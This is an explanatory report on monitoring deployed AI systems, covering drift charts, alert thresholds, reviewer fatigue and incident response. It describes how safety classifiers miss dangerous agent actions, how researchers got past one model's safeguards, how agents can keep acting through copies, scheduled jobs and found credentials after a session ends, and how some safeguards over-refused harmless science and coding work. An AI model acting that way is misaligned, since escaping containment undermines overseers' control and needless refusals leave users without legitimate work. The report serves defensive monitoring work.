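In an invented example, a group of hospitals uses a model to score 1,000 patients a day, and x_t is the standardised average risk score. On day 6, a laboratory starts reporting one test in different units. This raises every patient's score slightly and the daily average by about one standard deviation. The hospitals use k = 0.5.

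| Day | x_t | S_(t-1) + x_t - k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | -0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.8 | -1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | -0.4 | -0.6 | 0 |
| 6 (fault begins) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 (alarm if h = 4) |
| 13 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
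| 14 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 (alarm if h = 5) |

A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever one day is more than three standard deviations above normal, would have missed the fault throughout because no single day was that high. That rule gives a false alarm about every 741 days, but it takes 44 days on average to catch a rise of one standard deviation because only 2.3% of days exceed the threshold after such a rise.

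The operator can reverse the sign of x_t to detect a fall in the metric. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that researchers have applied CUSUM charts to clinical AI, and that only a few recent reports describe monitoring systems in operation.

### False alarms against speed

The usual way to choose h is by the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a fault. Siegmund's approximation gives both figures:

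average days to an alarm ≈ (e^(-2db) + 2db - 1) / (2d²)

Here b is h + 1.166, and d is the true average of x_t minus k. With k = 0.5, d is -0.5 when nothing is wrong and +0.5 after a rise of one standard deviation. For h = 4, b is 5.166, and the formula gives 338 days between false alarms and 8.3 days to detection.

| h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the fault | Patients with a wrong score by then |
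|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 | 8,300 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 10,300 |
| 6 | 2,573 | 12.3 | 12,300 |

Raising h from 4 to 5 delays detection by two more days, so about 2,000 more patients get a wrong score each time such a fault occurs, but the hospitals get about 0.7 fewer false alarms a year. h = 4 is clearly better if checking an alarm takes one analyst a day, but h = 5 may be worth the delay if every alarm means switching the model off in all the hospitals.

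The two columns grow so differently because the total tends to rise after the fault but fall when there is no fault. After the fault, it rises by an average of 0.5 a day, so each extra unit of h takes about two more days. With no fault, it tends to fall by 0.5 a day and can reach h only through a run of unusually high days. Each extra unit of h requires that run to continue, which multiplies the waiting time by about 2.7.

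These are averages, and individual waits vary widely. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* notes that, for a simpler kind of chart, the standard deviation of the time between false alarms is about as large as the average. If the same holds here, a chart with h = 4 has roughly an 8% chance of a false alarm in its first month.

Many AI faults begin with an update, so an operator can start the total above zero, say at half of h, whenever a new version goes live. JMP, another software maker, cites calculations showing that such a "head start" speeds up detection of a fault present from the beginning and has little effect on false alarms.

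Careful tuning matters less when outcomes arrive late. If x_t is an error rate that the hospitals can calculate only after eight weeks, detection takes about 64 days with h = 4 and 66 with h = 5. A less precise metric that is available on the same day would probably prevent more harm.

### Where the trade gets worse

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the fault raises the average by half a standard deviation, the allowance k cancels the rise and the total has no upward trend. Detection takes about 27 days with h = 4 and 38 with h = 5. For a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, it takes 77 and 142 days, because the total tends to fall and reaches the threshold only through random variation. A smaller k speeds up detection of small changes, but h must be raised to keep false alarms down. With k = 0.125 and h = 9.5, the chart detects the quarter-deviation rise in about 55 days,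 with the same 338 days between false alarms.

Errors are also harder to detect in small groups, because the average for 50 patients varies about 4.5 times as much as the average for 1,000. If the laboratory error affected only those 50, their average would rise by just 0.22 of its standard deviation, and a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would take about three months to detect it.

Seasonal patterns cause false alarms. If influenza raises the average risk score by half a standard deviation each winter, the chart will raise an alarm after about 27 days even though the model is working properly. The hospitals can compare each day with the same time in earlier years, but not when the system is new. Siegmund's formula also assumes that each day is independent of the last. In practice, days with high scores tend to cluster, so false alarms will be more frequent than in the table.

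Watching many metrics also multiplies false alarms. With 100 independent charts at h = 4, the hospitals would get about 108 false alarms a year. To bring the total back to one every 338 days, they would have to raise h to about 8.6 on every chart, and detection would take 17.5 days instead of 8.3. The nine-day increase is fairly small for 100 metrics because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h.

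### The vaccine precedent

Long before AI companies did, US health officials had to choose between waiting for reports and monitoring data continuously. In late 1998, infants began to receive Rotashield, a new vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013).

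The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already had a network better suited to the task, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links healthcare organisations' vaccination records to their members' later diagnoses. Researchers analysed its old data as if they had arrived week by week and found that this approach would have identified the Rotashield problem relatively easily. The network made weekly analysis routine in 2005.

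*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes weekly monitoring of five vaccines in a population of 9.2 million. For each vaccine, researchers chose five to seven possible harms in advance. Every week they compared the number of cases so far with the number in a comparison group or the number expected from past rates. If the difference crossed a threshold, they investigated. The test is closely related to the CUSUM, but it starts on a known date, when people begin to receive the vaccine.

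The researchers first used a test that required them to specify the increase in risk they were looking for, which could make the results misleading. If they expected 100 seizures and observed 120, a test for a doubling of risk would favor no increase, while a test for a 20% increase would show some evidence of harm. Davis recounts that the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this problem with a version called maxSPRT, which estimates the size of the increase from the data. A CUSUM with a large k is similarly poor at detecting small faults.

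The system's best-known success concerns MMRV, a vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). It went on sale in 2005, and CDC's advisory committee preferred it to separate MMR and varicella injections. Trials before approval had found more fever with MMRV, but only about 4,500 children in those trials received the vaccine. At the rate researchers later measured, that group would have had about two extra seizures, too few to stand out.

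Weekly monitoring detected an increase in seizures among children aged 12 to 23 months. Investigators then read the medical charts and confirmed 90% of the seizures that the computer records showed 7 to 10 days after vaccination. According to CDC's *What Clinicians Need to Know About MMRV Vaccine Safety*, 40 of 43,353 children who received MMRV had a seizure with fever during that period (about 9 per 10,000), compared with 128 of 314,599 who received the separate injections (about 4 per 10,000).

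In February 2008 the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV. In June 2009 it advised separate injections for the first dose in children under four, unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine. The final results, summarised by Marin, Broder and colleagues in *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine*, showed one extra seizure for every 2,300 to 2,600 children.

The number of seizures the monitoring prevented is harder to estimate. Advice first changed about two years after children in the study began receiving the MMRV vaccine, which had already been scarce since July 2007 because of a manufacturing problem. The monitoring therefore mostly benefited children who would otherwise have received MMRV after supplies returned. The choice of method also affected the speed of detection. *Connecting the data to the science* (Nelson, 2016) compared methods on data from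 four sites. One method produced a signal after 17,321 doses and another after 48,233. At the final estimate of risk, the additional doses correspond to roughly 13 extra seizures.

Yih and colleagues report that nine of the system's ten signals in three years proved spurious when investigated. The causes included poor estimates of past rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and chance. In an early test, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared safer than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials, because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. The result reversed once researchers adjusted for the trend. An AI company that improves its logging could see a similar false rise in errors.

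The weekly data were also useful when they showed no signal. When a few people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine in 2005, the data showed no increase in risk. Davis writes that this helped vaccination continue. Voluntary reports, like complaints, could not have given the same reassurance on their own.

### What AI deployments lack

Nelson attributes the MMRV result to a simple question, accurate records, and researchers who had worked with the same databases since 1990. The researchers knew which vaccine each child had received and when, and a seizure is serious enough that parents take the child to a doctor, who records it.

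AI companies have the first half of this. Their logs record which model version answered each request, and the time to the second, and a large service collects more cases in an hour than the MMRV study did in years. Companies can also create a better comparison group than the vaccine researchers had, by leaving a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks. Differences between the groups would then be due to the update or chance, not to the season.

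Developers usually lack data on outcomes. They can see that a chatbot gave medical advice, for example, but not whether the user became ill. Hospitals record both the model's prediction and what happened to the patient, which is probably why the best evidence on AI drift comes from medicine. In other fields, developers might ask a sample of users for permission to follow up, or work with an organisation that already records outcomes, such as a bank or a court.

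AI companies also have no common code for a harmful answer, whereas hospitals use standard codes for seizures, which let researchers add up cases from eight organisations. Even one company's refusal rate may count things that another's leaves out. A model such as GPT-4o may also change every few months, while a vaccine's formula can stay the same for years. Each update to a model can change what counts as normal for every metric.

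Davis also stresses steady funding and independence. The network had funding in ten-year cycles, and its researchers could publish findings that were unwelcome to manufacturers or officials. An AI developer usually monitors its own product and decides whether to investigate or disclose an alarm. An outside body could run the same weekly analysis without reading anyone's conversations, using a handful of counts from each company, much as the vaccine researchers used five to ten variables from each site.

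## Setting alarm thresholds: false alarms, misses and reviewers' time

Monitors that judge single events, such as agent sessions, usually give each one a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. On a CUSUM chart, a high threshold delays the alarm by a few days, but with these monitors it can mean missing an incident altogether.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them contain a real incident. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 incidents and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions. About 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 84 hours of review a day, or 14 reviewers working six hours each.

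precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision is low because there are about 100,000 harmless sessions for every incident. Better recall would hardly help, since even a monitor that caught all 10 incidents would have a precision of only 1%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million, roughly a hundredth of its current level.

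People who conclude from a low false-alarm rate that most alerts must be real are committing the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea in 2000 to intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins on computer networks. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thinks the field still does not clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate is. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they only later realized that the base rate was the reason.

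It also matters whether the false alarm rate is per session or per action. If the monitor checked every action, with the same 0.1% rate and 200 actions a session, about 18% of harmless sessions (about 180,000 a day) would raise at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

### Adding a second check

The company can run a slower, more careful check on whatever the first check flags. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

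| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents flagged per day | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alerts per day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 29% |
| Review time per day | 84 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Overall recall | 90% | 81% |

The company saves more than 80 hours of review a day but misses about one more incident.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, explains why the gain is so large. Each check multiplies the odds that an alert is real by its recall divided by its false-alarm rate. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The first check multiplies them by 900 and the second by 45, which gives about 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance that the alert is real.

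This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the second check repeats the first one's mistake on a tenth of the false alerts, about 118 false alerts remain instead of 20, and precision falls to 6%. If it repeats the mistake on half of them, 510 remain and precision is 1.6%. *Agentic Security* warns that checks built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, and calls two prompts to one model "one detector with extra latency".

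That seems too strong, judging by results from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It first gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, this second check cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. So a model can correct most of its own false alarms when it reasons before deciding.

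The second look also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A third look by the same model would probably not fix this error.

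Checks that use different evidence should share fewer mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a classifier that reads the conversation with a "probe", a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. On attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous information, the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone. The test covered only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the two also make different mistakes on harmless requests.

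An operator that worries more about misses can require the checks to agree before it clears an event. *HydroJEV* (2026) does this in one version of a system that looks for attacks and faults in water networks. A fast screen can close a case only if it judges the case harmless and a second method agrees. All other cases go to a slower reviewer. If the company had two independent monitors with the original error rates and reviewed whatever either one flagged, recall would rise to 99%, but the company would get about 2,000 false alerts a day and need 167 hours of review.

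### The cost rule

Whether a precision of 0.9% or 29% is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an event is an incident, c the cost of a needless stop, and h the harm that a justified stop averts. On average, stopping the event averts p × h of harm and wastes (1 − p) × c. It is worth stopping when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + h)

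If c is $50 and h is $5,000, the threshold is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%. The company should accept up to 100 needless stops for each incident it prevents.

In the example, if the company stopped every session that the first check flagged, it would waste $50,000 a day to avert $45,000 of harm. With both checks, it would waste $1,000 a day to avert $40,500. The second check is therefore well worth adding, even though the company would miss more incidents with it.

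These totals treat all alerts alike. The company could do better by stopping only the sessions that have more than a 1% probability of being incidents. But a score of 0.01 doesn't necessarily mean a probability of 1%, so the company has to check how often sessions with that score turn out to be incidents.

### Why the averted harm is hard to estimate

A shop can estimate h for a wrongful refund refusal by averaging past cases, but rare, severe harms have few past cases or none. Like an incident's duration, h also depends on what would have happened without the stop. Anthropic banned several scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not say that the scientists intended harm, or show that anyone would have used the models' capabilities for a real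 weapon. Even after an investigation, h in such a case could be anywhere from almost nothing to catastrophic.

The threshold falls from about 9% if h is $500 to 0.001% if h is $5 million. The lower figure equals the base rate in the example, so at that value of h the company would break even if it had no monitor and stopped every session.

Anthropic did something similar for one subject in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two reasons: misuse could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in its own tests. The new version still blocked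 professional work in areas such as virology.

A miss can also provoke a government reaction. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking the technique would avert little harm. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding work more often.

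An operator can often lower c more easily than it can estimate h. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm adds one retry. If every false alarm ended the session, a single one could make a long task fail.

### Blocking an action or asking a person

Asking a person to review a session costs less than stopping it needlessly, so review is worthwhile at a lower probability of an incident, but the reviewer may miss the incident or respond too late. Suppose a review costs $5 of staff time, and the reviewer stops a share q of real incidents in time and never stops a harmless session. Review is worthwhile when p is above 5 / (q × h). Blocking becomes better than review when p is above (c − 5) / ((1 − q) × h + c), because the expected cost of needless stops is then lower than the cost of the review plus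 the expected harm from incidents the reviewer fails to stop in time.

| Share of incidents the reviewer stops | Let the session continue | Ask a person | Block automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Below 0.13% | 0.13% to 4.3% | Above 4.3% |
| 13.6% | Below 0.74% | 0.74% to 1.0% | Above 1.0% |

The range of probabilities for which the company should ask the reviewer is wide if the reviewer is good and very narrow if the reviewer is poor.

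Two thresholds can also help when the third option isn't human review. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) tests software that accepts a face photograph, rejects it or asks for another one. At one setting, the software wrongly rejected 1.5% of the acceptable photographs and asked for a retake in 7.3% of cases. It rejected about 80% of the faulty photographs outright.

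### Measured rates

Developers publish few figures, and they measure different things.

| System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Production queries refused | 0.38% |
| Their successor, December 2025 | Production queries it would have refused | 0.05% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | Under 5% |
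| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Traffic sent to a weaker model | "A very small portion" |

Only the auto mode figure is a false-alarm rate. The others also include justified refusals, although these are probably a small share if harmful requests are rare. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports the Fable 5 figure and says that Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals. The description of GPT-5.3-Codex comes from OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which gives no number.

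The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the successor's improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' own tests, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so refusals fell by about a third. Two intermediate versions refused even fewer queries than the final one, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system's main advantages were its resistance to attacks and its lower computing overhead, which was less than a twentieth of the older design's. It too has two stages, and the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that needs more computing power.

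The false-alarm rate can also be much higher than average for people who work in a sensitive field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the older system flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general exam but 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. Fable 5's safeguards had a similar problem. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93% on a graduate-level science test, but 56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The safeguards must therefore have blocked answers to more than a third of the questions in a harmless exam.

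A better detector can reduce false alarms without missing many more incidents, which a higher threshold usually can't do. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often AI models declined to assess genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxin sequences and 38% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. These refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate classifier, but an operator should compare two monitors in the same way.

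A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing what it counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, a task Fable 5 blocked. Users benefit either way, but the figure doesn't show how much the classifier itself improved.

### Complaints from legitimate users

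Some of the angriest complaints were about safeguards that users couldn't see. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with requests that seemed to involve building advanced AI models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic apologised within days and promised to tell users whenever the model gave weaker help.

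In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account, ClaudeDevs, gave a practical reason for the secrecy, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company would also have had less evidence that its false-positive rate was low.

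OpenAI's users had similar complaints in February 2026. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reports noticing that the model was slower and finding in the logs that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. Another user, in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, accused OpenAI of locking people out through "false triggers about cybersecurity". OpenAI lets people regain access by verifying their identity, shows when it has switched models and gives users a command for reporting mistakes. Verification can reduce false alarms for security professionals, but they have to give up some privacy.

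Users may not know what set off the alarm. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the classifiers also read files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

### When reviewers stop paying attention

The malicious-command study recommends accepting more false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because a missed attack is worse. That works only if the analysts keep reading carefully, and people tend to stop taking alarms seriously after too many false ones. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is a familiar problem in hospitals and security teams.

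Claude Code provides some evidence of this among people who supervise AI agents. Outside auto mode, it asks the user for permission before running a command, and users approve 97% of these requests. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. In the company's first queue, a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved commands. Partway through, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

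Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less at stake because they weren't working on their own projects. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline, since the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. A professional whose whole job is to read alerts would probably do better than 13.6%. Still, the result is poor enough that an operator shouldn't assume its reviewers catch most of the problems they are shown.

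People also switch off alarms that annoy them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with these requests turned off.

Asking users for approval less often seems to help prevent harm. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a check, and runs the classifier on all other actions. It asks the user to step in after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

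Asking users about larger decisions may also help. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the rejections may have been unrelated to safety, but users were evidently reading the plans.

### How to choose and revise a threshold

An operator can choose a threshold in six steps:

1. Decide what an alert will do, and estimate c and h for each type of action, with a low and a high figure for h. If an action is irreversible and even the low figure is very large, require approval every time instead of relying on a score.
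2. Run the monitor on ordinary traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything. This shows how many alerts each threshold would raise. Measure recall separately, on past incidents and staged ones.
3. Compare the alerts with the time available. If the company has four hours of review a day, it can handle 48 alerts, but its two checks produce only 28. It could loosen the second check. If that kept 95% of the true alerts and 4% of the false ones, reviewers would have about 49 alerts a day, and overall recall would rise from 81% to 85.5%.
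4. If there are more worthwhile alerts than reviewers can read, start with those where probability times averted harm is highest. Then improve the second check, hire more reviewers or block some actions automatically.
5. Keep looking for misses. The company's two checks miss about two incidents a day, so reading 1,000 random unflagged sessions a day would find one only about every 500 days. Reviewers will usually find more by reading sessions that scored just below the threshold and following up complaints. Staged incidents in the review queue show whether reviewers are still paying attention.
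6. Revise the threshold after a missed incident, a model update or a change in what users do. Test the new setting on cases that nobody used to tune it, and count what it newly misses as well as what it newly catches. When Apollo Research, a UK safety company, retested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

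## Responding to an alert in time

An alert can help stop harm only after a person or a program reads it, chooses a response and carries it out, and the harm can continue in the meantime.

### Where the minutes go

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices. At 14:00 it misreads a file and starts paying 120 invoices again, one per minute. If nobody stops it, it will finish at about 16:00.

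| Step | When | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the alert | 14:00 to 14:01 | 1 |
| Waiting in the reviewer's queue | 14:01 to 14:41 | 40 |
| Deciding what to do | 14:41 to 14:51 | 10 |
| Carrying out the stop | 14:51 to 14:54 | 3 |
| Confirming that it worked | 14:54 to 14:59 | 5 |

By 14:54 the agent has made 54 duplicate payments, so stopping it then prevents 55% of the duplicates it would otherwise have made. The queue accounts for 40 of the 54 minutes before the stop. An instant alert would raise the share prevented only to 56%.

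While the reviewer confirms that the agent has stopped, further harm occurs only if the stop failed, for example because a second copy is still paying invoices. That harm continues until somebody notices. The reviewer should watch the shop's bank account, because the agent's status page may show only the copy that stopped.

The queue is long because the shop has one reviewer, who takes 10 minutes per alert on average and is busy 80% of the time. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for this situation, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy:

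average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

The average wait is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time (u = 0.5), 40 minutes at u = 0.8, and 90 minutes at u = 0.9. Keeping reviewers busy all day therefore slows responses to urgent alerts. At u = 0.8, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average wait to about 2 minutes and raises the share prevented to 87%.

Halving the review time works slightly better. If each alert comes with the relevant log and the rule the agent broke, and the reviewer needs only 5 minutes, the wait falls to about 3 minutes and the share prevented rises to 90%. The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, but a single fault can set off dozens at once. At night, the wait may last until morning.

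The shop could also pause the agent as soon as the alert goes off, as OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can do. The alert would still wait 40 minutes in the queue, but the agent would make at most two duplicate payments. If the alarm were false, some suppliers would get their money an hour late.

### Knight Capital's unread warnings

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after missing one set of warnings and then responding badly to a problem its staff could see. The system at fault was an ordinary automated program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, not AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) order against the firm, describes the events. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

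In late July, Knight installed new code on the program's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg would no longer stop when it should.

On 1 August, from about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had 89 minutes to act before the market opened at 9:30. The faulty server then began sending orders continuously, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of this trading.

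Senior staff noticed the unusual position when the market opened. But their monitoring tool didn't show the firm's limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With that guidance, they could have disconnected the system first and looked for the cause afterwards.

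An automatic limit would have been much faster. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Stopping the program, which handled about 1% of US share trading, would have made customers wait. That delay would almost certainly have been minor compared with the loss, which pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

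Alerts about AI agents could also go unread, as the emails did. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* advises against building a separate monitoring system for agents, because it produces "a second console nobody watches", and recommends sending agent alerts to the tools that security staff already use.

### Choosing a response

Responses differ in speed and in how much disruption they cause when the alarm is false. The speeds below are rough and depend on how well the operator has prepared.

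| Response | Speed | How easily the operator can undo it | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Under a second to a few seconds | Easily: the agent tries again | One delayed step |
| Pause and ask a person | Seconds to pause, then minutes or hours for an answer | Easily, unless the task has a deadline | Idle time and a reviewer's attention |
| End the session | Seconds to minutes | Only if the operator saved the agent's progress | Lost work, perhaps a half-finished change |
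| Revoke credentials | Minutes, or longer if nobody knows which ones the agent holds | With some work: someone must issue new ones | Everything else that uses the same credentials also stops |
| Roll back the model | Hours: about 24 for GPT-4o | Fairly easily | All users lose the update's improvements, and old faults return |
| Suspend the service | Minutes to hours | Easily in technical terms, but users may have missed something they needed | Everyone who depends on the service loses it |

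Blocking an action is the least disruptive response, but it leaves the agent free to look for another route. Ending the session prevents that, at least for that copy of the agent, but can cause damage. For example, an agent moving customer records between two databases may be stopped after deleting a record from one but before writing it to the other.

NIST's older guide to computer security incidents, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, lists considerations beyond speed and disruption: the need to preserve evidence, the resources a response takes, whether it contains all or only part of the problem, and how long it will last. Evidence is easy to lose with agents, because ending a session may delete the agent's working memory. If pausing the agent is enough to stop the harm, an operator can pause it and save a copy before ending the session.

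### Which tasks need a check before the act

Partnership on AI's 2025 criteria help to decide which tasks justify the cost of real-time detection: stakes, reversibility and the agent's freedom to act, which it calls "affordances". An agent that chooses its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and plans over many steps has more affordances than one that follows a fixed procedure, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade.

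| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Reasonable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Usually low | Yes, until someone sends or acts on it | Check samples afterwards |
| Sending a payment | High | Often not | Check each payment first, and hold large or unusual ones for a person |
| Deleting records | Depends on the records | Not without a backup | Check first, or delay the permanent deletion |

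Small details can change how an action is classified. Partnership on AI classifies creating content for websites and CVs as low-stakes, messages that could create legal liability as high-stakes, and sending any message as irreversible. A draft reply to a customer's legal complaint is therefore harmless until it is sent, but it needs a check before sending. If the agent can both write and send the reply, the operator should treat the whole task as sending.

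Operators can also make an action easier to reverse. If "delete" hides a record for 30 days before erasing it, a reviewer has 30 days to catch a mistake, and a 40-minute queue no longer matters. This doesn't help if somebody needs the record in the meantime, as with a patient's allergy list. Payments are harder to delay, but a shop could hold first payments to new suppliers overnight.

The three tasks differ less if the agent has many affordances. An agent that drafts text but can open files and call other tools might find a way to send its draft. Partnership on AI therefore recommends layers of checks before an action, while it runs and across several steps. Its criteria don't give numerical cut-offs, so two operators could reasonably assess the same agent differently. The criteria are most useful for deciding where to spend a limited monitoring budget first.

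### Why agents are harder to contain

Staff can usually contain a faulty server by disconnecting it. An AI agent, however, may be running on a server that works properly, and processes it has started elsewhere can continue after staff switch that server off.

Suppose the shop's payment agent has its own login to the bank, an access key for the cloud company that stores the invoices, and a password it found in a shared folder. It has also scheduled an hourly payment job with the cloud company and started two copies of itself to work faster. Ending the original session leaves all of this in place. The shop must stop the copies, cancel the hourly job, revoke the login and key, and change the password. Only the bank can hold payments it has already accepted, so the shop must also ask the bank to hold them.

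NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published its findings in November. ExecutiveGov reports that participants said isolating a single machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach several tools and connected services. The findings call for more attention to revoking credentials and to "authorization-scoped containment", which means cutting off what an agent has permission to do, wherever it is running. Participants also said that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss an agent's unauthorised actions.

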